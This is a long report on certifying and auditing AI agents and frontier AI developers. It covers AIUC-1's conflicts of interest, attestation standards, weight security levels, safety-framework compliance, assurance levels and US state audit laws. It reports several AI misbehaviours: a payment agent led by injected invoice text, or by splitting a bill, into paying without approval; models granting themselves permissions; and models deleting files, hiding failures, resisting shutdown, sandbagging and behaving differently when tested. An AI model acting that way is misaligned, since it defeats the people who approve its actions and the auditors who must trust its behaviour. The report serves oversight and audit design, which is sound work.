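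Fees give AIUC a reason to pass agents, as they do any certifier. Its power over the auditors is more unusual, because it accredits them and also performs half of the audit. Before Sensiba was fully accredited, it audited Cresta, a customer-service company, while AIUC watched. This is a sensible way to check a new auditor's competence, but an audit firm that later thinks AIUC's tests are too easy would have to say so to the company that can withdraw its accreditation. ISO certifiers do not have this problem, because ANAB accredits them but does not share the auditing.

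Another complication is that AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, according to Mindgard. If AIUC certifies an agent built on Claude, a customer should know about that investment, although it is not evidence that the tests were lenient.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them careful, since AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Underwriting Superintelligence*, they presented the standard, audits and insurance as parts of one strategy. Their reply has some force, because a SOC 2 auditor bears none of the bank's loss after a careless test, so bearing even a small share would be an improvement. An insurer also sees claims and could use them to write better tests.

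Its force depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites unnamed media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and earns a commission, while a partner such as Beazley issues the policies and pays claims. AIUC may earn an extra commission if losses stay low.

As a hypothetical example, suppose AIUC charges $50,000 to certify an agent, and the provider pays a $100,000 premium to insure against a $2 million loss. If the tests suggest a 10% chance of that loss within the year, the expected claim is $200,000. A company that both certified the agent and paid the claims would take in $150,000 and expect to pay out $200,000, so it would do better to refuse the provider.

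A company that earns only a 15% commission takes in $65,000, including the certification fee, and pays no claims. If it also earns a 5% bonus when losses are low, a 10% chance of losing that $5,000 has an expected cost of $500. Even if one claim eliminated the bonus on 100 such policies, the expected cost would be $50,000, so certifying the doubtful agent would still be profitable.

The partner would object. It can refuse to cover the agent or stop working with AIUC after a bad year, and the fear of losing a partner may restrain AIUC more than any bonus. But this protects the insurance business, and the certificate only indirectly. Mindgard describes the insurance as something a company may buy after certification, and AIUC faces no insured loss from a certified agent that has no policy.

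Losses also come too late to be a good guide to the quality of the tests. If AIUC insured 20 agents, each with a 2% yearly chance of a large loss, there would be a 67% chance of a year without one. If careless tests doubled the risk to 4%, that chance would still be 44%, so a year without claims would not show whether the tests were careful. The business is young, and InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* identifies the voice-software company ElevenLabs as the first to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance for agents would be mainstream within a few years. If he is right, there will eventually be enough claims to test his company's argument.

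Insurers pay only for losses they have agreed to cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a model the buyer has declared, used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the buyer cannot explain. The bank's loss could fall outside such a policy, and the insurer would then have no reason to guard against it. Before giving the founders' reply any weight, the bank should ask whether the agent is insured, who would pay and whether the policy covers unapproved payments.

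The conflict of interest would be smaller if another body accredited the auditors and AIUC published how many agents fail. The AICPA could press for both before the full launch. For now, an AIUC-1 report is useful evidence that someone tested the agent by attacking it, but the bank should bear in mind that the company behind the report has several reasons to want the agent to pass.

### A payment nobody approved

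The bank wants to find out, before a thief does, whether the agent can pay a $900 invoice without an employee's required approval. This could happen if the approval rule is only a line in the agent's instructions and an invoice contains hidden text claiming that a manager has already agreed. The agent might also try to be helpful by splitting the bill into two $450 payments, each small enough not to need approval.

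The SOC 2 report would probably not reveal that the agent could make unapproved payments. The auditor could find that the right people approved the agent's access and every change to its code, even though the weakness remained. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might show that the provider had listed unapproved payments as a risk, and a STAR for AI entry might describe a control against them, but neither requires anyone to test the agent by attempting such a payment.

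A SOC 1 report could cover payment approvals, because payments end up in financial records and the provider might set an objective that staff approve them. The auditor could sample payments and check for approvals. But if the agent made 40,000 payments over $500 in a year and 20 of them lacked approval, a sample of 25 would have only about a 1% chance of including one of the 20. It would also miss the split invoice, since neither half exceeds the $500 limit.

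AIUC-1 is the most likely of these schemes to expose the weakness. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, lists unsafe tool use and weak rules for escalating to a human among the risks the standard covers. But AIUC could only have found the flaw if it attacked the agent while it was connected to a payment system and subject to an approval rule. Tests of an earlier version that only answered questions would have missed it. The bank also set the $500 limit itself, so the certified agent may have had a different limit or none. The bank needs the test report because a certificate would at most confirm that the agent passed.

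For more specific evidence about its own set-up, the bank could commission an independent validation, which banks already use for their risk models. The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* describes a validation of AI agents that check banks' customers for financial crime. The accounting firm Kaufman Rossin reviewed the agents' accuracy and whether their decisions could be traced. It noted that a human must review each case before the final decision.

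Sensiba's alternative to a SOC report is an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The bank could ask the accountant to match every payment in the last quarter with an approval record, after adding together payments to the same recipient on the same day. Both sets of records are electronic, so the accountant would not need to sample them. If the records were complete, the accountant would find any unapproved payment made that quarter. To learn whether the agent could make an unapproved payment, the bank would have someone attack a copy of it with test accounts and no real money.

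An insurance policy might repay some of the loss, but the bank could not learn from it whether its agent can act without required approval. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027. It is designed for cases where an AI system acts without such approval, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

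Taking the decision away from the agent would be better still. The payment system can reject any payment that would take a recipient's daily total above $500 unless an employee has separately entered an approval. The agent must not be able to create that approval itself. The risk is plausible, since Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". A SOC 2 auditor knows how to test whether the agent's account can write to the approval records, because that is a question about access.

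## Whether a frontier developer's safety claims can be attested

An accountant can check whether a bank's payment agent can write to the approval records, because the access system records the agent's permissions and the provider is responsible for that system. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also make claims about how safe their models are. An accountant could examine some of those claims today in much the same way, but nobody has yet agreed on what would count as passing for the others.

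### What an attestation needs

AT 101, the older attestation standard whose text the PCAOB preserves, requires someone other than the accountant to be responsible for the subject matter. For a claim about a model, that would be the developer, which cannot base its assertion solely on the accountant's tests.

The accountant also needs suitable criteria. They must be relevant to the subject, free from bias, and complete enough that no omitted factor would change the conclusion. They must also be measurable, so that competent people applying them to the same facts would ordinarily get similar results. If the criteria are too vague for that, the accountant should decline the work. AT 101 also forbids a review, which is cheaper and gives less assurance, when vague criteria prevent an examination, so a developer with a vague safety claim cannot buy a review instead.

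Criteria ordinarily count as suitable if a group of experts has released them for public comment. A company may also write its own criteria, as frontier developers do in their safety policies, but the accountant must then check that they are relevant, unbiased, complete and measurable.

The accountant must also be independent of the developer, be able to obtain enough evidence and know the subject. Specialists can supply some of the knowledge. For a claim about biological weapons, an accountant could hire a virologist, but would have to understand enough to explain what the virologist's work should establish and to judge whether it did.

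### Who can reach the weights

Suppose a developer claims that only 40 named employees can access the weights of its newest model. The head of security could sign that assertion, and the list of names is a clear criterion. The auditor could compare the list with the permissions on every server that stores the weights, check how those permissions changed during the year, and try to open the weights from an account that isn't on the list.

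The hard part of auditing who can access a model's weights is finding every copy. Developers save many versions of a model and sometimes install a customized one in a customer's data center. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. An auditor who starts from the developer's inventory will miss any laptop not listed there. The auditor would also have to count administrators as having access if they cannot open the files but can give themselves permission to.

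The developer also has to define "reach". The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorized group get to the Mythos Preview model. Using a model is different from holding a copy of its weights, so a claim about weights could remain true after such an incident. A customer worried about misuse would need a separate claim about who can use the model.

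An accountant could already attest that, over a stated period, controls at the storage locations the developer listed gave access only to the named staff. But there is no reliable way to show that the list covers every copy, and no evidence about attackers who bypass those controls.

### RAND's security levels as criteria

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, proposes five levels of security against theft, SL1 to SL5, defined by the kind of attacker a developer could withstand. A developer at SL1 can hold off amateurs, at SL3 criminal gangs and insiders, and at SL5 a state that has made the theft a top priority. A summary of the same title from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack and mentions preliminary benchmarks for the levels.

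The scale is clearly relevant to the theft of weights, but whether it is measurable depends on how the developer words its claim. No auditor can stage a top-priority operation by a foreign state, and two experts could easily disagree about whether a company would withstand one. They are much more likely to agree on whether the company has adopted a listed set of measures. An accountant could therefore attest that a developer meets the benchmarks for SL3, but not that it would stop a criminal gang from stealing its weights.

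*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins such a list for the top level, SL5. It adapts a catalog of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, to AI data centers. The June 2026 version has 43 controls in ten families and is meant to help developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. A developer could satisfy all 43 controls and still have a serious weakness in its software, so the list is not yet complete in the sense of AT 101.

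According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are working on the standard, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. They know the subject, but some are helping to write criteria for their own employers. An accountant would have more reason to trust the standard if outsiders had been able to comment on it.

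Securing the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 methods of attack on that knowledge, which a person can pass on in a brief conversation, and proposes a second set of five levels. But RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so someone would still have to turn it into requirements before an accountant could use it.

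*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 today. That is an outsider's estimate, and an attestation against the SL3 benchmarks would clearly improve on it.

### Whether the company followed its safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risks. It typically describes dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards that must be in place. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether the company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework's requirements are enough.

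Accountants commonly examine compliance. PCAOB's AT 101 lists corporate governance and compliance with laws among the possible subjects of attestation, and *AT Section 9101* explains how accountants can examine defense contractors' written answers to a questionnaire. Frontier developers' safety frameworks are difficult to attest because of their wording. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so it would have complied even if it had consulted nobody. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative" and wrote that they "will keep being refined", so an auditor would need to know which version applied on the day of the decision.

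Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each commitment into controls. As an example, they take the objective that a safety case, the developer's structured argument that a model is safe, should stay accurate after release. They list five controls for it:

- two named employees monitor the safety case
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback
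- staff review the possible threats every quarter
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release

An auditor can answer yes or no on whether the developer complied with each control. But full compliance wouldn't show that the framework works, because the safety case could have been wrong for months without either of the two monitors detecting the error.

They also describe a maturity scale, on which the reviewer grades a process from 1 (informal and inconsistent) to 5 (best in class). This suits work such as forecasting when a model will become dangerous, which has no obvious pass mark. Reviewers have more room to disagree about grades than about controls, so an accountant would probably prefer the controls.

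To verify the claim that the company followed its framework before release, the auditor would check that the test results, the approval and the activation of the safeguards were all dated before the release, and that the company released the version it had tested. The auditor would also have to look for late changes to the framework, because a developer that removed an inconvenient requirement shortly before release could still truthfully claim compliance.

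A reviewer would need more evidence than board minutes and organization charts. Homewood and colleagues also list internal reports, staff messages, interviews, system logs and the reviewer's own tests. Employees may keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or because a successful release would make their shares more valuable. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

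No single kind of firm has all the skills for this work. In Homewood and colleagues' ratings, the four largest accounting firms score high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, while firms that specialize in testing AI models have the opposite scores. The obvious solution is for an accountant to lead the work and use the model testers as specialists, which AT 101 allows.

An accountant could attest now that a developer complies with its safety framework if the developer had first written the framework in testable terms. The frameworks still lack precise commitments. An opinion on compliance also would not cover whether the commitments are strict enough, since a company that promised only one afternoon of testing would comply fully by doing it.

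### Whether the model could help make a biological weapon

A developer might claim that its model gives no serious help towards a biological weapon. "Serious" implies a comparison, and the help could range from saving a trained virologist a week of reading to guiding a novice through a step they would otherwise fail. The developer would have to specify whose work counts, which steps matter, what other tools the person has, and how large an improvement is acceptable. Otherwise, two competent examiners could answer those questions differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

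Direct evidence is also hard to get, because nobody can ethically test the claim by letting volunteers build a weapon. Examiners have to use substitutes, such as difficult biology questions or conversations between the model and an expert, and then show that good scores on them correlate with real help in a laboratory.

To defend its claim, the developer could try to show that the model lacks the ability even with its safeguards switched off. If the examiner accepts that, the safeguards hardly matter. Otherwise the developer has to show that the safeguards stop people from using the ability, and then rare failures matter. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past the safeguards. An examiner who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finding nothing. A user who makes 3,000 such attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

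The examiner's identity may also affect the result. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but an examiner looking for rare dangerous answers should not use an account that is recognizably an examiner's.

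An accountant working with biologists could already attest that the developer ran a specified set of tests on the version it released and reported the results accurately. The biologists could add that they found no evidence of serious help, given a stated amount of time and level of access. To attest to the safety claim itself, they would need an agreed threshold for serious help and better evidence that the tests predict it.

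### Whether the model might act against its developer's intentions

The claim that a model poses a low risk of acting against its developer's intentions is the hardest of these to test. A model might delete files it should have kept, hide that it failed a task or interfere with attempts to shut it down. The claim doesn't specify a probability, a time period or which acts count. It is also a prediction, and AT 101 says that "soft information" such as forecasts allows a wider range of reasonable estimates than measured results do.

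A developer could make part of the claim measurable. If it claimed that the model deletes protected files in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks of a certain kind, an auditor could run the tasks and count the deletions. But nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes, because even one would be unacceptable.

Counting is also reliable only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model might sandbag, which means performing worse in a test than it can. According to Krywko, older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person they were talking to, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field does not really know how to solve this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample the model's behavior when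 it has no sign of being watched. Steinhardt replied that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so an auditor would want both samples and deliberate tests.

An accountant could already attest to some of the controls around the model, for instance that it cannot delete certain files without an employee's approval and that alarms reach someone on duty. Outside experts have also begun to assess the developer's argument that the risk is low. Their judgment may be valuable, but equally competent experts could disagree with it, so it is not an attestation in the accountants' sense. Attesting that the risk is low would require a definition of low risk and tests that still work on a model that can recognize when it is being tested.

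### An audit of the whole company

Accountants' attestation is only one approach to this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a broader kind of audit that also draws on aviation safety, product testing and penetration testing. Several of its authors work for organizations that would carry out such audits or profit from them, including AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, and the model testers METR and Apollo Research.

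The auditor would do two kinds of work, verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power the developer used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice, even where the developer has made no claim about them. An audit limited to verification would favor developers that claim little. For example, it would not examine a developer's internal research models if the developer had never mentioned them.

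The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of weapons
- unintended behavior, from serious errors to loss of human control
- failures of information security, including theft of weights and customers' data
- harmful effects of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm

Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that did not fit either involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, or did little harm. The researchers deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

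The audit covers the whole company, whereas a SOC 2 audit covers a system the company has chosen. Brundage and colleagues argue that a narrower audit would mislead people about a frontier developer. An auditor might find the public model well protected and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The developer might connect the model to a new tool after the tests. Two harmless answers from separate conversations might be dangerous when combined. Even if the public service is well guarded, a thief might copy the weights from a research server and run the model without any safeguards.

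The auditor would therefore examine the developer's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters because training a powerful model uses a great deal of it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its records account for 97. If training a dangerous model takes at least five units, the developer cannot have secretly trained one on those chips. If the records account for only 80, the missing 20 units would be enough to train one, and the auditor would need to ask more questions. This calculation requires the auditor to know how many chips the developer has.

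Auditors would need more access than most outside testers now get. This could include versions of the model without safeguards, training logs, incident reports, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect the developer's secrets, auditors could work on its premises or on computers it monitors. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

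The audit's conclusions would also be conditional. A finding might hold only for a certain version of the model, with a certain filter switched on and no new tools connected. If the developer changed any of these, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor reviewed it again. Governance and security culture might need a full examination once or twice a year, and each new release would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the live service for changes. By comparison, a SOC 2 customer normally gets only a gap letter between reports.

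### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. A higher level means the auditor has taken less on trust, so a company could receive a damning report at a high level. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| | Time | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Cost | When feasible |
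|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents and key staff | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
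| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; continuous monitoring; power to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

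They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 in the near term.

An AAL-1 audit could support a statement that testers spent three weeks with a model and found no evidence that it gives reliable help with biological weapons, but the audit could miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks whether the model it examined is the one customers use. This would confirm that the developer followed its framework for a particular release, provided the developer wasn't lying.

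An AAL-3 audit should catch most attempts at concealment, including a large secret training run. But even an AAL-3 audit leaves uncertainties, including unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. The auditor could therefore be confident about what a developer had done to control its model without knowing whether the risk was low.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to satisfy a party that expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an agreement between the United States and China on minimum safety standards.

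"Frontier AI Auditing" considers AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3) very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The auditor would have to know that nothing important was missing, which is hard when an employee could carry the weights out on a USB stick. The auditor would also need to see the developer's most sensitive information without endangering it, and to notice changes that take only seconds. Partial solutions exist. Rewards for whistleblowers could bring hidden projects to light, and cryptographic proofs could let a developer demonstrate a fact about a model without revealing the model. But researchers have tried one of the more promising systems for confidential tests only on small models that were not in commercial use.

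The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments beginning soon after January 2026. In the same proposal, Brundage and colleagues thought that models were at least a few months away from being able to scheme against an audit in very sophisticated ways. That minimum has since passed, so auditors have less reason to rule out such scheming, though models may still be incapable of it.

Putting auditors inside the company is a low-tech way to notice changes quickly, and US regulators already do it at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors among a developer's staff was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo expects auditors to find it hard to criticize staff they go for drinks with. Rotating auditors would help, but each new one would need months to learn how the company works.

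Fees can also threaten an auditor's independence. At AAL-3, the proposal requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. Brundage also co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes these audits and faces a milder version of the same problem. *The Launch of AVERI* lists AIUC and some employees of frontier developers among the institute's donors, none of whom provides a majority of its funds. Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also offered it free use of their models.

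### How far the comparison with SOC 2 holds

An argument for extending SOC 2 to frontier developers could start from how banks use these reports. Banks rely on providers they cannot inspect because accountants test those providers against settled criteria. The providers change slowly enough that last year's tests still matter, and they fail often enough for sampling to detect it. They are mostly honest with the auditor, and a customer who dislikes the report can switch providers. If all this is also true of frontier developers, the same kind of report should work for them.

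The argument that a frontier developer's safety claims can be attested is fairly strong for claims about access to weights and compliance with a framework, but weak for claims about biological weapons or a model's intentions. Some of its premises are doubtful even for SOC 2.

Criteria are the most obvious difference. The Trust Services Criteria leave much to judgment, but they went through public comment and auditors have years of practice with them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted criteria with enough detail. The closest is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers matters such as evaluators' independence and access. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". The lack of criteria may be temporary, as it was for security under SAS 70.

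Frontier models also change quickly. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days so far that year. At that rate, a twelve-month Type 2 period would span about seven releases. If the auditor then took as long to sign as ANS Group's did, the developer would typically have released another model before the report was signed. A developer's rules about passwords and approvals change more slowly than its models, so a yearly report on those rules would still be useful. But a report on a model's behavior needs the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose.

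Sampling is least likely to catch a lapse that happens only once, and at a frontier developer a single lapse may be disastrous. If a developer carried out 400 training runs in a year and one broke its safety rules, a random sample of 25 would have about a 6% chance of including that run, and no chance if the developer had left it off the list from which the sample was drawn.

SOC 2 attestation also depends on honesty, as the allegations against Delve showed. But AI developers have stronger reasons to conceal a problem, because a delayed release could cost them far more than losing a SOC 2 customer costs a software company. Unlike an access log, a model may also behave differently when it is being examined.

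Customers have some power over frontier developers, and large customers can ask for an audit before they buy. But they have few suppliers to choose from, and a developer without customers can refuse an audit without losing business. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers put little emphasis on business customers or on releasing anything at all, and give Safe Superintelligence as an example.

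### How audits could do harm

An audit could give people false comfort. Investors and governments might treat a favorable AAL-1 report as proof that a model is safe, though the auditor had only a few weeks and took most of the company's statements on trust. Financial auditors have long had the same problem with readers who think a clean opinion rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues reply that each report should state its level of assurance and its limits. This would help careful readers, but others will see only the number, and developers may advertise "AAL-2" as companies once advertised being "SAS 70 certified". It would be safer to require anyone who quotes the level to state in the same sentence what the auditor did not test.

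The audits could also turn into box-ticking. Once a test becomes a target, developers have reason to train their models to pass it, and a fixed list of tests soon falls behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues want to fix the goals of an audit and leave the methods to the auditor. That creates some tension with AT 101, because two auditors who design their own tests may get different results. One compromise would be to fix the number of expert hours, the access and the definition of a failure, but keep the tests secret and change them each time. Auditors' results would then be roughly comparable, and developers could not prepare for particular tests.

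A developer's secrets might leak through its auditors. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They also cite the Capital One breach, and write that the intruder found the weakness during a compliance review. The FBI's complaint describes no such review, so that example is doubtful. The worry is still reasonable, since a stolen model could do far more damage than a stolen audit report.

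The risk of exposing confidential information depends on the claim being audited. An auditor can check who has access to the model weights from permission records, without opening the weight files. Reviewing the safety framework requires reading sensitive documents, but the auditor can do this in a supervised room without taking copies. Only the deepest tests require access to the weights, and a developer can have these run on its own machines. A developer can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold unfavorable findings. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators lets the company redact proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. An independent arbitrator who could read the full text would be a better judge of them than the company.

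The hardest objection to answer concerns people who are not customers. If a provider loses a bank's payroll file, the bank suffers and can demand a better report next year. If someone used a model to help start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, so they would have no contract, no right to read the report and no way to ask for a stricter test. Customers might even prefer a weaker audit if it meant an earlier release or a lower price.

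Brundage and colleagues offer partial remedies. The developer would publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Governments could refuse to buy AI for health or defense from unaudited developers, and insurers could charge those developers more. A developer that neither sells to governments nor needs insurance would probably submit to an audit only if it chose to or if a law required one.

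## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which no other US state does. California has instead passed laws about who may audit AI companies. Six technology companies have promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the promise.

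Earlier laws, including the California and New York statutes and parts of the EU's AI Act, relied mostly on developers' own disclosures, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to manage the risks and publish their evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its system for outside assessment. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic.

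New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar except for Illinois's audit provisions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says these provisions have "no analog in California or New York law". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put New York's threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people, compared with 50 in the other two states. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York's amended act as close to the others in its definitions and thresholds, so the figure of 100 may predate the amendment.

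| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Firms that audit AI companies | Large frontier developers | Developers that sign and whose models pose "systemic risk" | The six companies that signed |
| Is an outside audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Signatories accept outside tests of models, with exceptions | No, but the companies promise one |
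| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework; internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | – | The model's risks | Whether controls work as intended |
| Who may audit | A competent third party with access to experts in frontier safety | Registered auditors, some with a state credential | – | Qualified outside evaluators | Any "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
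| Independence | No financial interest in each other; no fee that depends on the result | No impairing interest; no audits of the auditor's own work | – | Evaluators must be independent | No definition |
| Who reads the report | The state and the public, with redactions | The audited company | – | The EU's AI Office | A committee of the board |
| What follows a bad one | The attorney general may sue | The report lists remedies; a court may consider the audit | – | The AI Office may use its powers under the AI Act | The committee ensures repairs |

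### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The audit requirement applies to a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares small companies an expense they might not be able to afford, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a model as powerful as any competitor's, and the law would presumably not require an audit.

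The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, so the signed act may differ in places. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the weights of unreleased models and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties and assesses its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

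In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a compliance review, because the developer decides how strict its framework is. The developer can relax the framework if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. An auditor could therefore report full compliance with a framework that experts consider weak.

The audit could also cover a developer's statements about catastrophic risk. The same part of the act forbids such statements from being materially false or misleading, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If a developer has published a claim that its model gives no serious help towards making a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with that clause would have to ask what the claim was based on. The auditor would only need to judge whether the developer had reasonable grounds for the claim, which is much more manageable than proving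 it true.

The act sets no minimum for the auditor's time and no equivalent of an AI Assurance Level, so one developer could pay for a few weeks of work and another for six months. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants use that phrase for standards for auditing financial statements, which include no tests for AI models. The auditor does not have to be an accountant, so a firm of model testers could take the job if it can show that it is competent. It would then have to decide which auditing standards to follow.

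The act bars an auditor from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other. It sets no minimum size for that interest, so an accounting firm whose pension plan holds a few Google shares might be unable to audit Google. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The Illinois act includes none of the remedies tested in Gujarat, such as random assignment of auditors and back-checks.

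The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but may have to read documents on the developer's premises, and the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets whose theft could be dangerous, but they also make the audit harder to check. If the auditor had to leave its notes behind, a peer reviewer might find very little in its file. It would be sensible for the developer to keep a sealed copy of the auditor's papers that a reviewer could open on site.

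Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact material as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

Under the engrossed text, even the attorney general is entitled to see only a redacted copy of the report on request, and so cannot easily judge whether the developer's redactions were justified. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would explicitly have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

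A developer that receives a bad report has no specific duty to follow the auditor's recommendations. But failing to comply with its own framework is a violation, and the published report would contain much of the evidence the attorney general needs for a lawsuit. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million about every half hour. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so skipping the first one might save money. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. The act's penalties do not include stopping a developer from training or releasing a model.

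Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would help them find and fix problems early, and they would not have to publish its results.

A developer could eventually satisfy the Illinois act by complying with federal rules. The state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it requires independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the act's. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois act. The White House Accord does not seem to qualify, because it has no terms on reporting incidents and imposes no requirements.

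### California starts with the auditors

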